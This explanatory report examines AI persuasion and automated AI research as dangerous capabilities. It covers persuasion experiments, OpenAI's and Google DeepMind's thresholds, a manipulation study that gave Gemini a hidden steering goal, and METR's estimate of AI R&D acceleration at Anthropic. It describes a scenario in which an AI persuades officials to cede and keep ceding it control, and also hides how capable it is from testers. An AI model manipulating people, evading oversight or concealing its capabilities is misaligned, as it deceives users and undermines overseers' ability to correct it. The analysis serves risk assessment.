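When AI supplies the labour for persuasion, the main obstacle can become getting voters to take part. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election and one side loses by 80,000 votes. To win, it needed to convert just over 40,000 of its opponent's voters. If one conversation in a hundred changes a vote, that takes about four million conversations. At 14 minutes each, they would take one person about 500 years of full-time work. AI removes this obstacle, but the campaign would still have to get about four in five of its opponent's voters to spend 14 minutes arguing with the AI.

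The experiments avoided this difficulty by paying people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also acknowledge that, for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

Trust may be less of an obstacle. In a study that AIhub describes, a chatbot's arguments made people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories, even when they thought it was a human expert. The effect therefore seems to have come from the arguments rather than from any special faith in AI. However, the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, and the AI might not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

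The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that about a third of the effect on American voters' preferences remained after roughly 41 days. That effect was initially under three points, compared with about ten in similar experiments in Canada and Poland.

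How long a persuasive effect has to last depends on the harm. A fraudster needs the victim to believe the story only until the money has gone, and a campaign can talk to voters the day before they vote. Someone who wants to turn a population against its neighbours has to keep persuading people for years.

Outside the laboratory, there is more evidence that people use AI for persuasion than that it works. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. An investigator who uncovers a covert operation may be able to count its accounts and the replies they received, but can't easily tell how many people changed their minds. A campaign could learn more by randomly choosing which districts the AI contacts and comparing the votes, but a covert operation has good reason to keep such results secret.

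The bottleneck also depends on the actor. Propagandists without an audience gain little from a more persuasive model, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. A company that runs a popular chatbot therefore already has an audience. If that company, or someone who had secretly gained control of its model, wanted to push a political view, the model's persuasive skill could matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise warn that persuasive AI could give power to its suppliers as well as its users.

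### Why OpenAI tracked persuasion and then stopped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Its argument was about a constraint: strong persuasion is rare and takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce it at almost no cost. OpenAI set four levels:

- **Low:** as persuasive as a low-quality article;
- **Medium:** as persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person;
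- **High:** as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent";
- **Critical:** persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

The models that beat the debaters are hard to place on this scale. They are well above Medium, which OpenAI compared to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce. They are far from Critical, because just over half of the people who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to the AI. High is difficult to assess because someone who changes a whole country usually has followers, status and access to the media as well as good arguments. OpenAI was grading the persuasiveness of content, so a model could be better than anyone at persuading people in conversation and still not clearly reach High.

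OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, The Decoder reported. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its 2025 framework and didn't keep it even as a research category. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion "risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

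It didn't specify which of its five tests persuasion fails, but there is a case to be made on each.

Persuasion probably passes the plausibility test, at least on a generous reading. For example, someone could use AI to convince people to refuse treatment during an epidemic. The later steps of this pathway are uncertain, because people have to act on their new beliefs, and doctors and relatives may talk them out of refusing.

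It is harder to judge whether persuasion passes the test of measurability. Researchers can measure persuasion in experiments with thousands of people, which is far more than they can do for biological weapons. But OpenAI requires measurements that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a 13-point shift of opinion in a paid survey may be weak evidence of whether an influence operation could cause thousands of deaths.

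The severity test counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A foreign government that secretly swung an election would seriously harm democracy, but that harm would count only if it led to one of these. The test can't fully explain why persuasion was removed, because the 2023 framework had a similar bar for catastrophic risk and still included persuasion.

Propaganda and fraud are ancient, but before AI nobody could afford to have skilled persuaders hold separate conversations with millions of people. OpenAI's net-new test takes account of scale and cost, so AI persuasion seems to pass it.

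Persuasion does worst on the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Public opinion usually changes slowly, and opponents can answer back.

OpenAI now deals with persuasion through other policies. It prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use for campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

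OpenAI also supports technical standards and laws that would help people identify where content came from. These may help people spot a fake video, but they are unlikely to weaken a persuasive argument much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

### Could people be persuaded not to undo the harm?

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects strongly to the removal. The only technical explanation he could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts the reasoning for that requirement, since people can often deal with a harm after it starts. But he argues that this may not work for persuasion, because the people who would have to undo the harm might no longer want to.

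Suppose an AI convinces a government to give it control of a public service, and then convinces officials that every complaint about the service is mistaken. The officials could in theory take back control at any time, but in practice the harm would be irremediable for as long as they believed the AI. Mowshowitz adds that a model at the old Critical level could presumably convince people that it wasn't at that level, which would also make it hard to test.

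The evidence so far gives only limited support to this worry. Most of the AI's effect disappeared within months, so a single conversation with the models of 2025 and early 2026 doesn't prevent people from returning to their earlier views. But people may talk to the same chatbot every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

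Mowshowitz is also mainly concerned with future models that persuade much better than these. He thinks a company should start measuring a risk long before it becomes a problem. This is a good argument for at least making persuasion a research category, which would commit OpenAI to improving its tests without requiring it to restrict any model.

### Why Google DeepMind added a manipulation level

Flynn and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's new level in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this is reasonably likely to result in additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

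Google DeepMind agrees with OpenAI that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. But it uses these points to argue against very costly measures to protect a model with this capability from theft, and still recommends the same level of security as for its CBRN and cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI excludes slow and reversible harms from its framework. Google DeepMind's approach seems better here, because a slow harm can still be very large, even though its speed affects how strong the safeguards need to be.

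It also tests for manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one answer. Others read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, the researchers offered participants choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or investing part of a bonus.

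The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave another version the same kind of goal but no instruction to use those techniques, and told it not to deceive people.

On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs and their willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did. The version told to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies and the other version in 8.8%, yet their effects did not differ significantly. In finance, both versions persuaded more people to invest than the cards did. The results for health were weaker, and the version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so evaluators can't assume that a test in one country applies elsewhere.

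Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, and distinguish it from persuasion by facts and evidence. But in their public policy study and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models could change minds without relying much on manipulation. A model that overwhelmed people with accurate but one-sided facts might do as much harm as a manipulative one, and it isn't clear that the threshold for "manipulative capabilities" would cover it.

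Having a threshold also doesn't ensure that a model will refuse to help. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the most extreme topics. The test measured propensity, so it doesn't show which model would have persuaded the most people. But OpenAI had better safeguards than Google in this respect, even though it had dropped persuasion from its framework.

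### Many small harms

Persuasion can do a lot of damage without causing a recognisable disaster. Akbulut and colleagues studied small effects because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

Suppose someone uses AI conversations to discourage 30 million people from taking a common medicine, and this raises each person's chance of dying that year by one in 10,000. About 3,000 more people would die, but nobody could tell which deaths the AI caused. Few of the 30 million would notice any harm from their own conversation.

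It is unclear whether this case meets OpenAI's criteria. The harm is severe if OpenAI counts the total. It is "instantaneous or irremediable" if evaluators treat each death as the outcome, but may not be if they treat the outcome as the loss of public confidence in the medicine, which happens gradually and which doctors can work to reverse. The effect would also be hard to measure. If one person in a thousand would have died anyway, a trial would need to follow about three million people to detect the difference reliably, and no ethics committee would approve it.

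Musheno's definition works better for the example. It explicitly counts an increase in scale, and it doesn't require a harm to be sudden, permanent or above a certain size. If the person couldn't have held 30 million conversations without AI, and there is good evidence for the rest of the pathway, the capability is significantly dangerous under this definition.

However, his image of a gate doesn't fit, because the first death could come after a few conversations and the total rises steadily from there. Evaluators would have to choose a number of deaths and ask whether the model made that number feasible. They would also need to apply "materially" to the whole campaign, because if they judged each of the 30 million conversations separately, they would dismiss a one-in-10,000 risk each time.

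The definition can also cover too much. By the same reasoning, a model that writes slightly better alcohol advertisements could be significantly dangerous, because a small increase in drinking across a country would kill people. Even if it is, making the model less persuasive would be a poor safeguard, since a health service could use the same skill to convince people to drink less or take their medicine. A company would do better to look for signs of a harmful campaign, such as one customer using thousands of accounts to push the same false claim.

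## Automated AI research: a capability that speeds up others

Automated AI research is dangerous indirectly, because faster research could bring other dangerous capabilities before people have prepared for them. Finding a better way to train AI models doesn't hurt anyone in itself, whereas finding a flaw in a hospital's software immediately gives someone a way to attack it. Six of the twelve developers' policies that METR compared in December 2025 covered automated AI research for this reason.

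### From faster research to harm

The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Developers' own reports support this.
2. Models improve faster as a result. There is outside evidence of this at one company, Anthropic, but the size of the effect is uncertain.
3. The improvement extends to dangerous abilities, such as hacking. This is an assumption.
4. Safeguards, oversight and society's defences don't speed up as much. This is an assumption.
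5. Someone, or an AI system, causes severe harm before they catch up. This is also an assumption.

The first constraint on this pathway is the shortage of skilled AI researchers. This shortage slows developers, most of whom don't intend harm, and so also delays every attack that needs a more capable model than anyone has today.

The assumption about safeguards matters most. Suppose that at the current pace, a model that could help novices make a pathogen would arrive in four years, and governments need three years to set up better screening of DNA orders. The screening would be ready a year before the model. If AI research doubles in speed, the model arrives in two years, and novices could use it for a year before the screening is ready. But if AI also helps governments finish the screening in two years, that gap disappears. AI can probably speed up writing the screening software more than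 passing a law that requires suppliers to use it.

Faster research could also make AI systems harder to control. Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים* reports that more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, warned in a 2026 paper that people will understand models less as they take a smaller part in developing them. They also warned that attack capabilities could outpace defences, and that a country or company with a large lead could gain exceptional power. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 20 of 25 AI experts in an earlier survey called the automation of AI research a "severe and urgent" risk. This shows that many specialists find the pathway credible, though nobody has tested its later steps.

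Dangerous abilities might not all improve together. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. They think progress could be concentrated in tasks whose results are easy to check. If so, AI might get better at hacking much faster than at biology, because a computer can check whether an exploit works, whereas somebody has to test a virus in a laboratory.

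Musheno's definition can cover this capability, since a model that removes a shortage of researchers could make harm possible much sooner. But the same reasoning can make the definition too broad. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an economic loop in which better models earn more money, which pays for more computers to train even better models. A model that is merely good at bookkeeping might therefore lead to dangerous capabilities sooner by earning money for its developer. To keep the definition useful, evaluators would need to name a later capability and estimate how much sooner it would arrive.

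### Thresholds for a process

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set thresholds based mainly on how much AI speeds up their research.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same effect as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generational improvement in one fifth of the time, sustainably for several months | OpenAI's progress in 2024 |
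| Anthropic, "dramatic acceleration" | Capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because AI is automating the research | The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much |

The wording for Anthropic follows *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, in which METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarizes the company's July 2026 policy. Anthropic's threshold also applies if the company expects such a pace but hasn't yet observed it.

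OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of one fifth of the time. At the High level, OpenAI requires only security controls for this category, whereas for biology and cybersecurity it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. This makes sense because the danger comes mainly from the developer or a thief using the model, rather than from customers asking it questions.

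A test of research tasks can't show whether a company has reached most of these thresholds. Suppose programming takes up 40% of the time in a research project and a model makes it ten times as fast. The whole project then takes 64% of the original time, making it only about 1.6 times as fast. The model could get a perfect score on programming tests, but people would still spend as long as before choosing experiments and waiting for results.

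Measuring the whole process avoids this mistake, but a company may not notice an acceleration until it has lasted for months, and outsiders can't measure it without internal data. The result also depends on the company. The same model might speed up a laboratory with plenty of spare computers but do little for one where researchers already have to wait for computing time.

OpenAI's "superhuman research scientist" condition is meant to give an earlier warning. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find or something else may run short.

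### Doing the work and speeding it up

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The 26% figure is for August. In a public report that month, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The two claims are compatible, because research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast if the work Claude led had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old speed. Claude can also help with work that people lead, so the real speedup could be larger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that greater AI participation in research doesn't by itself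 demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

Anthropic was less certain in private. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks, and it doesn't show how much time the system saved, because the help could have been a one-line correction or an hour of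 rewriting.

OpenAI's researchers use agents much more than they used to. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on them rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

These are all the companies' own measurements. In November, METR published a more independent one.

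### METR's estimate

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's result varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses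 the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. Employees thought the effect was much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a company whose staff did 55% of their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed would be only twice as fast overall.

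Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its twofold threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement is partly about how much of the speedup to attribute to AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The baseline matters too, since progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

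Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That danger is real if the pathway is credible, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

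### Is the feedback strong enough?

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building its successor. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no more researchers or computers. In their model, this happens if:

return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research × effect of better algorithms on capabilities > 1

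All three terms are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on capabilities at about 6.5, measuring capabilities by the exponential of the ECI.

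Suppose researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, so that they can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. On these figures, using the same computing power as before would add about 4.5 points to the next model's ECI score. But the easiest improvements would now be gone, so keeping up the same pace would take about twice as much research effort. Without more people or computers, the new model would have to make research twice as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, which would make research only about 50% more productive, so progress would slow down.

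The 9% is a rough estimate based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. In a July 2026 note, two of them wrote that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of only about 1.7. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each further gain requires exponentially more computing power and money, and there was no sign that progress was accelerating.

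METR's report has since weakened the last of these reasons. Public models still give Naam some support, since Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. Naam's other two reasons still stand, though both could weaken as models improve.

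A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress enough to matter. If each improvement leads to another 60% as large, which is roughly what the 9% estimate implies, the first improvement and all those that follow add up to 2.5 times the first. A company that kept adding researchers and computers could then progress more than twice as fast as it would without the loop. Its pace would eventually level off, but people would still have less than half the time to prepare for each new capability. The indirect pathway to harm therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

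### When people stop being the bottleneck

If human labour still limits AI research, hiring more good researchers should speed it up noticeably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power for experiments, then compare their progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If extra computing power helped a lot but extra researchers barely helped, labour would no longer be the bottleneck.

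Another sign would be agents that keep making important improvements without human help. METR tested six models on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, starting from a version that people had already made very efficient. The models could spend up to $10,000 but made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. Human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. The test used models from early 2026, so newer ones might do better.

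The agents started from a highly efficient version, which matters because an agent may be able to find only the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent improving an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but may get only the low-hanging fruit. An agent could make ten quick improvements to a neglected program and then none. Evaluators therefore need to check whether it still makes progress after the easy improvements are gone.

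Computing power could become the next bottleneck because researchers have to test their ideas, often by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas a month and enough computers to test 100 of them. If AI raises the number of ideas to 10,000, the company can still test only 100. It will progress faster only if AI also picks better ideas or finds ways to test them with less computing power. Running AI agents also takes computing power, which may leave less for experiments.

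Data could also run short. AI can generate practice problems in mathematics and programming and keep those with answers it can verify, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes doubts about whether this approach will work as well in other fields.

Once computing power or data is the bottleneck, making a model better at research would add little speed, and chip supply might become more useful to watch than the model's abilities. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.
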